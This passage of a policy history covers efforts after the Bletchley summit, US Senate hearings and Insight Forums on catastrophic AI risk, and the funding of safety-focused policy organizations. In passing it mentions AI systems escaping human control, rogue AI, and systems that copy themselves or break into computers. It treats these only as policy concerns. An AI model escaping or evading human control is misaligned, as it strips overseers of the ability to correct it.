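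The summits' names reflected the change in agenda, as the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi, which India hosted in February 2026. Clifford had told the committee in 2023 that South Korea and France had agreed to host their summits as AI safety summits. But each host could set its own agenda, and the Bletchley signatories had created no permanent body to hold later hosts to the original one.

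### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying again through the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. Britain will hold the group's presidency in 2027. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to use that position to broker a global AI agreement. On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human direction.

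The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

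The second and third guardrails cover reporting and outside scrutiny, which the policy organizations had asked for before Bletchley. The first is harder to turn into a rule because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Those should show whether governments could check that a developer was complying.

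Burnham has not said whether the compact would be binding. He wants an international agreement before any dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had argued in 2023 that Britain would lead more convincingly if it first made clear how it would regulate at home.

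The compact will need American and Chinese support, as Krasodomski (2026) wrote in *How the UK should push for safer AI* for the think tank Chatham House. Both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, which required little of them. Accepting independent checks on their leading developers would be a much larger concession.

The scientific panel is the only institutional design from 2023 that now exists. Bengio's report continues as the International AI Safety Report, and in August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training. No international body yet inspects AI companies or certifies national regulation. The United States restricts exports of AI chips, as Trager and colleagues suggested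 certified countries might, but it decides alone which countries may buy them.

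## Testimony at congressional hearings and the Senate AI Insight Forums

The Bletchley summit left regulation to each country, and in the United States only Congress could pass the licensing law that several of the organizations wanted. In 2023, senators heard about catastrophic risk from AI mainly in public committee hearings and the closed AI Insight Forums.

### How hearings and forums differ

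The chair of a committee or subcommittee invites a few witnesses to a hearing, usually after talking to the senior member of the other party. Blumenthal and Hawley ran two of the hearings described here, with three witnesses at each. The witnesses swore an oath, made short opening statements and then took questions from one senator at a time, in seven-minute rounds. The committee later printed the whole exchange.

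Organizations without a witness can still get a document into the record. Blumenthal added a three-page memo from the Future of Life Institute to the record of the May hearing. He also added a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another non-profit.

The Insight Forums were the idea of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who thought ordinary hearings were not enough for a technology developing this fast. He and three colleagues, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, chose the guests and moderated the discussions. The press and public could not attend. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, on 13 September, but they could not ask questions. Later forums lasted two or three hours and had between 15 and 21 guests.

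Many participants submitted written statements, which Schumer's office published, but there is no public transcript. Outsiders know about the discussions from those statements, the senators' summaries and what participants told reporters. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published on the website Tech Policy Press, collects much of this material. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". But the format let people speak more freely than at a hearing, and let some of them speak for longer. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of time.

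### Altman proposes a licensing agency

On 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. He went further under questioning, according to the May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should require licences too, and that a new agency should have the power to issue and revoke them. He also mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global standards.

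The other two witnesses disagreed. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, wanted a Cabinet-level organization for AI, an international agency, and safety reviews before release, similar to clinical trials. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She thought existing regulators could do most of the regulating, though she conceded to Graham that some tools might need a licence.

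The senators were receptive. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. But he doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise.

The senators had not necessarily accepted the argument about catastrophe. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered at length about jobs. Marcus then told the subcommittee that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Durbin and Graham spoke mostly about social media, which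 they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time, and a senator could support a licensing agency for that reason alone.

### Amodei, Bengio and Russell

By the next hearing with AI scientists, on 25 July, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed a new regulator. In the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he says the regulator should also pay for research into defences against AI systems that escape human control. This time all three witnesses, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the extinction statement.

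Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the subject with biosecurity experts and found that existing models could supply some of the specialist knowledge an attacker would need, though unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years. He asked Congress to:

- protect the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers
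- require new models to pass safety tests before public release, including tests by outsiders and government security experts
- fund research on testing, through the standards agency NIST and a planned national computing resource for researchers

He warned that without good ways to measure risk, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He did not ask for a licensing agency in his opening statement, and his co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing. But a test that every model must pass before release has much the same effect as a licence.

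Bengio asked for licences that would require the people and organizations holding them to evaluate and reduce potential harm and accept independent audits. The government would restrict systems with unacceptable risks. He also wanted much more safety research, and several secure, non-profit laboratories to work on defences against rogue AI. More than one country would oversee the laboratories, and they would be in different countries in case one of the governments stopped being democratic. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, but he did not explain the calculation to the senators.

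*Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper published earlier that month, reached Congress through a famous scientist when Bengio cited it in his written statement. It did not introduce the idea of licensing there, since Altman and Graham had already discussed it in the same subcommittee in May. Four of the paper's authors were affiliated with OpenAI, and Altman's proposal and the paper may have come partly from the same discussions.

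Russell supported outside testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body. He also wanted people to have a legal right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a compulsory off switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. Regulators would recall any system that broke the rules, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. He estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups working on human-level AI, far more than any government could spend on safety research. His recall rule would give companies a strong reason to spend their own money on understanding how their systems worked, because a company could go out of business if it failed to show that its system would not break the rules again.

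Blumenthal said support was growing in both parties for licensing, audits by third parties or a new regulator, limits on certain uses, and transparency. Much of that list went into the framework he and Hawley published six weeks later. But he was wary of agencies that become captive to the industries they regulate, and wanted people to be able to sue AI companies as a check. He also dismissed a pause, telling two of the pause letter's best-known signatories that it would not happen because AI development had become a gold rush.

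The other senators spent much of their time on different subjects. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, low-paid Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT, and a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where many AI chips are made. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake election videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' rights. Hawley also questioned whether the leaders of either party would allow a vote. He said that in his time in the Senate there had been much talk about regulating big technology companies but no movement on serious legislation.

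### RAND and Georgetown

On 19 September a Homeland Security subcommittee heard from Jeff Alstott of RAND, who had worked on technology at the White House, and Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown's CSET. Alstott's request was the most technically detailed of the year. The transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), records six proposals:

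1. Owners of large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, would report them to the government, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation.
2. Developers of models several times larger than any yet built would have to protect them from theft.
3. Independent assessors would examine these models before, during and after training, much as the aviation regulator reviews rocket launches. The government could hold back a model until its developer fixed the problems.
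4. Companies and officials could share safety problems with each other under legal protection.
5. Companies that sell synthetic genes, or the machines that make them, would check who their customers were.
6. They would also screen orders above a certain length for dangerous sequences.

The first proposal closely resembles the rule on clusters in Biden's executive order, which came out six weeks later, but the order's threshold was about ten times higher. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach 10¹⁹, compared with 10²⁰ in the order. RAND also helped prepare the order, so its ideas could reach the White House more directly than through Senate testimony.

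Murdick was more cautious. He advised Congress to rank threats by severity and time to prepare, collect reports of harm from AI, look for gaps in what existing agencies covered, and adjust policy in small steps. He said nobody yet knew how to build superintelligent systems, so the government should fund research and watch for warning signs.

Murdick and Alstott disagreed about biological weapons. Murdick thought dangerous information was already so easy to find that chatbots might not change much, and that screening DNA orders was a higher priority. Alstott replied that missing knowledge had been the last barrier to such attacks, and that AI would continue to lower it. In his opening statement, he had told the subcommittee that existing AI could help someone cause a pandemic. But when Senator Maggie Hassan, the chair, asked about the risk, he said RAND was still measuring it by comparing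 how quickly teams with and without AI could plan an attack. His opening claim went further than the evidence he could give. Both witnesses supported screening synthetic DNA, which would make an attack harder wherever the attacker got the instructions.

Hassan wanted to go further than either of them and eventually require AI hardware to run only "fundamentally safe systems". Murdick told her he knew of no clear way to do that yet. The senior Republican, Mitt Romney, said he was more terrified by AI than hopeful about it, but had understood only about half of the recommendations. He did not believe senators could write such detailed safeguards into a bill, and wanted to put one person or agency in charge and let them hire experts. He was later one of the four senators behind the April 2024 framework on extreme risks.

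Both witnesses spoke partly for their institutions. RAND published Alstott's written testimony as *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), and Murdick (2023), in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, credited CSET's research with many of his ideas. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also testified that year, to the House Science Committee.

### Who got a seat at the forums

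The four senators later published the names of everyone who took part, in a document they issued as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The lists for the nine forums have 174 entries. Five people went twice, so there were 169 individuals. Grouped by main affiliation, the seats divide as follows:

| Group | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade associations | 77 | 44% |
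| Think tanks and other non-profits | 34 | 20% |
| Civil rights, civil liberties and consumer groups | 18 | 10% |
| Academics, apart from safety researchers | 18 | 10% |
| Labour unions | 16 | 9% |
| Current and former officials, and others | 6 | 3% |
| Safety researchers outside companies | 5 | 3% |

Some people could belong to more than one group, so the smaller differences between totals mean little. The five safety researchers are Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a non-profit that studies how law could reduce extreme risks. The company total includes Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, who both worked on safety, as well as several executives who had signed the extinction statement.

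The Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND had no seats. The two British organizations would have been unusual guests, but the absence of the Center for AI Safety is more surprising because it had organized the year's best-known warning. Unions alone had three times as many seats as safety organizations, so safety organizations did not dominate the forums by number of seats. Companies had by far the most seats, including 19 of the 31 listed for the first forum, the only one that most senators attended.

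### Tegmark's case for a licence

The Future of Life Institute had a seat at only one forum, the second, which was held on 24 October and covered innovation. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, Tegmark (2023) divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems, and "uncontrollable" systems that far exceed people at almost every mental task. He argued that the first two could provide nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of, so the country could innovate without building the third.

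He made five recommendations:

1. Highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow systems for high-risk uses, should need an independent audit and a licence before release. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable.
2. Developers should meet strict cybersecurity standards. Anyone who bought or rented large amounts of computing power, or carried out a large training run, should have to register.
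3. A single federal authority should regulate general-purpose AI and advise other agencies.
4. Developers of advanced general-purpose systems should be liable for the harm they cause.
5. The government should spend more on safety research and on ways to measure risk.

Tegmark's proposals combined the two lists the institute had published in the spring. They included liability and research money, which the institute had left out on 30 May. They no longer included a separate demand for a pause, but Tegmark wanted the government to refuse all licences for uncontrollable systems until it could be "absolutely certain" of keeping them in check, which would amount to a ban with no end date.

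He presented all this as a way to protect the industry. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he wrote, the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years, and better oversight could probably have prevented the accident. A similar disaster could do the same to AI. But opponents of licensing could point out that regulation after the accident made new plants so expensive.

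Tegmark also quoted the extinction statement and named Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei among those who had endorsed it. He fairly used it as evidence that the companies themselves acknowledged the danger, but did not suggest that they supported his five recommendations.

Tegmark's licensing proposal did not persuade the forum. Marc Andreessen, the investor who had published a manifesto against slowing AI the week before, also attended. Evan Smith, who ran the supply chain company Altana, told VentureBeat that the most extreme proposals included a new federal agency to license "all things AI". Smith was pleased to hear firm objections, and worried about five or six companies controlling the technology. Tegmark's proposal did not go as far as Smith's description, since most narrow AI would not have needed a licence. The senators' official summary of the forum does not mention licensing, but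 it records that everyone agreed the government should spend much more on AI research.

The economist Anton Korinek attended the third forum, on jobs. The institute had borrowed his 2021 plan for an AI council. According to a University of Virginia headline in Miller's tracker, he urged the senators to plan for several scenarios for how AI could affect work. The senators had invited him as a labour economist, and the tracker does not record whether anyone discussed the council.

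Other participants wanted Congress to focus on different concerns. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the fourth forum that some AI products, such as software that judges job applicants from video, did not seem to work for anyone. He suggested minimum performance standards for the most consequential decisions. At the sixth forum, Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation defended open models, arguing that software is more secure when many outsiders can inspect it. He accepted that AI might pose security risks in future but told Miller that tying them to open source was a "red herring". Tegmark, by contrast, had wanted a model's licence to limit publication of its weights.

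### The session on doomsday scenarios

The eighth of the nine forums, held on 6 December, was devoted to catastrophic risk. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* gives the forum's purpose as reducing the risks of AI in order to "maximize the benefits". Only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of it.

Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants up to 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", informal terms for the probabilities that very advanced AI will end in disaster and that it will go well. Bourgon said the chance of disaster was at least 10% but told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered, because the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette were both unacceptable. Russell refused to answer, saying that asking for a probability treated the outcome like the weather, when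 it depended on what people decided to do.

Several participants put the probability of disaster at zero. Russell said that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, and was surprised that the senators had invited them to discuss extreme risk. If he was right, their answers deserve some suspicion, though a financial interest does not make someone wrong, and Kaplan's company, Anthropic, had warned of catastrophic risks while selling AI. Russell argued more persuasively that nobody in the room claimed to know how to control a system more capable than people, even though many of them said there was no risk.

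Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, did not give a number either. She put the risk in the same range as other unproven, hypothetical dangers, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole. The analogy is weaker than it looks because physicists have a well-tested theory of what happens in an accelerator, while nobody has one for advanced AI. Okezue Bell, who led the youth organization Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation could grow into much larger dangers, and that dealing with them now would help prevent long-term ones.

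Participants also discussed whether companies such as OpenAI were using warnings about AI to bring in rules that would keep out competitors. Attendees told Miller that the rest of the room quickly rejected this theory. The senators' summary records wide disagreement about catastrophic risk, and agreement that there should be more research and a standard way of assessing risk. It does not mention support for a licence, a compute threshold or any other specific rule.

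The forum on national security followed the same day. Schumer mentioned China eight times in his short opening remarks, and the technology companies asked the government to make "big bets" on AI.

### The roadmap of May 2024

In late November, Schumer promised legislation within months. At the last forum, he said Congress would keep working on bipartisan legislation (Fortune, 2023). In May 2024, the four senators published a 31-page roadmap that contained no draft law of its own and mostly advised Senate committees on what to consider.

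In its roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group urged the government to raise spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year, as a national commission had recommended. The section on safeguarding against AI risks takes up less than two pages. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They also asked committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, with "proxy metrics" where tests could not yet measure its capabilities directly. Training compute is the obvious example, though the senators did not mention it.

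The table compares the main requests that witnesses and forum participants had made with what the roadmap recommended.

| Request | Who made it | Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | Altman, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark | None |
| New federal regulator | Altman, Marcus, Russell, Tegmark | None |
| Compulsory tests before release | Amodei, Alstott, Tegmark | Work out when a requirement would be justified |
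| Reports on large computing clusters or training runs | Alstott, Tegmark | None |
| Liability for developers | Tegmark | Consider whether new standards are needed |
| Sharing information about safety problems | Alstott | Explore whether a special centre is needed |
| Money for NIST and the national computing resource | Amodei | Yes |
| Screening of synthetic DNA | Alstott, Murdick | Money for safeguards; no screening rule |

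The senators accepted requests for money and turned most of the requests for rules into questions. They did the same with artificial general intelligence, asking committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy. This put the subject on the Senate's agenda, which would have been hard to imagine two years earlier. The senators also suggested studying when the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems and whether AI chips could have built-in security mechanisms, an idea related to Shavit's proposal.

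Some of this caution probably came from the senators' search for points on which both parties and more than 150 experts could agree. Almost everyone at the forums could agree on research funding. At the first forum, every participant raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, but that role could mean anything from Tegmark's licensing authority to IBM's rules for particular uses.

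### What Congress did next

By December 2026, Congress had passed neither an AI licensing law nor Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill.

Congress did act on a narrower problem, the sharing of intimate images without consent. The roadmap had supported considering legislation against this, including for deepfakes, and the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime in 2025. The roadmap may have helped a little, but the practice already had identifiable victims and hardly anyone defended it.

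The executive branch ended up answering the senators' question about exports in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's models.

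## Private advice, staff placements and funding

The policy organizations also worked in private, writing memos for officials, paying for staff in government offices and circulating draft proposals. In the United States, much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. It recommended grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, usually paid them.

### Memos and secondments in London

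A secondment is a loan of staff in which a researcher keeps their job at an outside organization but works temporarily in a government department, under its officials. The researcher may help to write the policy, rather than only sending officials a memo they can ignore.

In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI privately advised the British government, lent staff to its science and technology department, and spoke at the Bletchley summit. The centre's annual report does not give the number of staff it lent or describe their tasks, so outsiders cannot link their work to any British decision.

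The centre also lost staff permanently, announcing three notable departures between early 2023 and spring 2024. Two went to Anthropic and the third, Lennart Heim, went to RAND, which shows how small the field was. Heim had joined as a fellow with little experience about two years earlier. The centre credits his work on computing power with shaping policy in Britain and the United States, though employers tend to be generous in farewell notes.

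AI companies had private access to more senior people in government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence, according to the New Statesman (2026).

### Paid fellows in Washington

American congressional offices have few staff who understand AI. A non-profit can pay the salary of a specialist who works in an office as a fellow, while the office decides what the fellow does. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this in both Congress and federal agencies.

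The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known AI policy fellowship. Open Philanthropy started the programme in 2021 with a call for applicants interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy told them that fellows in Congress would brief members, prepare for hearings and draft legislation. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme from the start, then turned it into a separate organization.

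Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks. They then approach offices and think tanks, which choose whom to take, and Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates earned $70,000, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Zwetsloot said much higher pay would attract people who would never stay on for a government salary.

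Congressional offices were keen to have such people. Open Philanthropy noted that fellows at TechCongress, an older programme, each received seven offers in 2020. The year before, 100 offices wanted one of the 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

The first group, in 2022, had 15 fellows. Open Philanthropy lists two in Congress, three in federal agencies and ten at think tanks and other non-profits. The programme cost $2.87 million, or about $191,000 per fellow, including training and grants to some of the hosts.

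By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working in the offices most important to AI legislation. Bordelon found one working for each of the three senators who ran the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed AI licensing with Josh Hawley, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Photographs show at least two fellows at the first forum, which was closed to the press.

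The fellows' placements are easier to establish than the work they did. Young's office said its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow and that the senator made the decisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan.

### Who paid, and how much

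Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants, and American tax filings record others. The table includes Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, its later grants to the center, and two Good Ventures entries, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The figures for CSET and for RAND's biosecurity grant come from Bordelon. The 2023 figure for Horizon comes from Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings.

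| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | $55 million | Launch of the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| The fellowship that became Horizon's | January 2022 | $2.9 million | First group of fellows |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5.2 million | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | February to October 2023 | $7.3 million in three grants | Philosophy fellowship, general support and a final grant |
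| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, research fund, graduate school and China studies |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | General support |

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend the gifts to RAND at his discretion. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists $50 million in private grants for 2020 to 2024, including $39.3 million from Good Ventures. Losing Good Ventures would not have forced RAND to close, because most of its income comes from government research contracts. CSET, by contrast, got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy.

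Horizon depended heavily on the same source. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in November 2023 that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one funder among several. But Good Ventures gave almost 99% of the money in Grantable's list for that year, though such lists can miss gifts from individuals. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organization, so Good Ventures' gift could have covered more than four years of spending at that rate.

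The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on Vitalik Buterin's gift. Lobbyists in Washington must file quarterly reports on their spending and the subjects they lobby on, and the European Union's register asks organizations for their costs and funding. These disclosures are an imperfect guide. The European register, for example, was the basis for reports that Musk's foundation, rather than Buterin, was the institute's main funder. Lobbying reports also leave out fellows' salaries and research grants to think tanks, which is where most of Open Philanthropy's money went.

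### A licensing draft for 40 congressional staff

On 19 April 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. According to Bordelon, who obtained the email, the plan was to persuade Congress to pass licensing rules that would "constrain the proliferation" of the most advanced systems.

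Alstott told recipients in an email that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished.

Staff in both parties had a worked-out licensing plan about four weeks before the Senate hearing that made the idea famous, and almost three months before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency at that hearing, on 16 May. Bordelon did not report which offices received the plan or whether anyone used it, so it cannot be tied to the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September.

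Circulating unfinished drafts is routine in Washington. But a congressional aide who gets a proposal from a senior RAND scientist may give it the weight of RAND's research, even if it carries a disclaimer. Because the draft was private, opponents of licensing also could not respond to it. Alstott later made a similar case publicly at the Senate hearing in September.

### RAND's part in the executive order

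RAND had unusually good connections in the White House. Matheny had coordinated technology policy there until June 2022, and Alstott had worked there too. While in government, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan to help write AI policy. Buchanan came from CSET, which Matheny had founded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Taxpayers therefore covered his salary, unlike a Horizon fellow's.

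In late October 2023, Matheny said at an internal RAND meeting that the organization's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October.

Politico reported in December that RAND's role went well beyond analysis. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the report in a letter to Matheny. According to his summary, Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4, which included the duty to report large training runs. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

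Both descriptions could be accurate, since an adviser can write pages of text and let officials choose what to keep. Cruz went too far in claiming that the order captured all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. The order did cover large computing clusters, protection against theft and the screening of synthetic DNA. But even if RAND drafted section 4, the order fell short of what Alstott recommended. It made developers report their safety tests but gave the government no power to hold a model back, and its threshold for clusters was about ten times higher than his.

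Cruz was also a hostile source. In his letter, he presented the order as a plan to censor Americans' speech and demanded the name of every RAND employee who had worked on it. Still, Matheny's remark, the spokesperson's statement and Politico's reporting all indicate that RAND contributed. The evidence for this is far stronger than the evidence for any memo in London.

RAND received $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the same month as the order. The timing looks bad, but the gift's stated purposes were broad, and it followed a smaller gift for similar purposes in April. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis.

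### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The Future of Life Institute's campaign in Brussels had begun earlier and was more public. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 would have regulated AI mainly according to how it was used. From then on, the institute pressed lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems too, so that the companies that built the models would have duties of their own. OpenAI argued to European officials in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself.

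ChatGPT made the gap in the draft obvious, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. The institute campaigned against the change. The agreement of 8 December kept binding duties, with stricter ones for models above the compute threshold.

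The institute got most of what it wanted, but it had powerful allies. Parliament's negotiators were defending their own mandate, and the AI Now Institute and dozens of other signatories had asked for much the same in April. The Centre for the Governance of AI also reports that its paper on the risks of open models came up in the final negotiations. The institute's best claim to influence is that it raised the issue in 2021, when few politicians had heard of foundation models.

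### Conflicts of interest

The critics mainly objected that Open Philanthropy had too many ties to the companies Congress was trying to regulate. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Matheny joined the trust that oversees the company in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

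Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". He thought fellows should not work on any subject in which their funder had a policy interest.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the funder or its grantees. He said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised that any profit from the company would go to philanthropy. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's trusteeship and that he had no financial stake.

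These answers address the suspicion of profit fairly well, but people can give one-sided advice without being paid for it. Muehlhauser recommended the October gift to RAND while on Anthropic's board, and Matheny decided how to spend it while on Anthropic's trust. An official who consulted RAND, CSET and a Horizon fellow might think that three independent sources agreed, when all three had the same main donor and some of the same people.

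Britain had a similar dispute. Byline Times (2023) pointed out that Paul Christiano, a member of the government's AI taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made the OpenAI grant. His Alignment Research Center was also a government partner for the summit. The science and technology department did not answer when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

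### Disclosure and selection

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House ethics office, thought Horizon hid where the money came from and wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Open Philanthropy had published the first grant with every fellow's name and host, and Horizon listed its fellows on its website. But Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give an updated total for the fellows.

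Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied choosing fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. Zwetsloot said Horizon does not send fellows to particular offices or take policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also said in the document that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

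The early programme selected fellows at least for their interest in the subject. That could have skewed the advice offices received, even if nobody told the fellows what to write. The effect is limited because offices choose their own fellows, and a senator who dislikes a fellow's opinions can pick someone else.

Privately paid government staff were not new. Winters (2022) described in *Playing Both Sides* how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid people in the White House science office. Horizon's defenders also pointed to TechCongress and the AAAS as established programmes of the same kind. The comparison is fair, though Horizon has since given money to both, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

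### Present harms and the shortage of expertise

Other critics worried more about what Congress would neglect than about who profited. Deborah Raji, the audit researcher at Berkeley, feared that legislators would overlook bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress might seriously consider AI only once.

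RAND replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. CSET said some of its researchers stressed present harms, and Levine said many of Open Philanthropy's grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. Zwetsloot gave examples of fellows who had studied how to audit AI tools for fairness or helped run a free COVID test programme.

The danger Venkatasubramanian described did not clearly come about, though he had a point about Congress's limited attention. Civil rights and consumer groups had more than three times as many seats at the Insight Forums as safety researchers from outside the companies. Less than two pages of the Senate's 2024 roadmap covered AI risks, and the AI-related law that Congress passed in 2025 dealt with intimate images.

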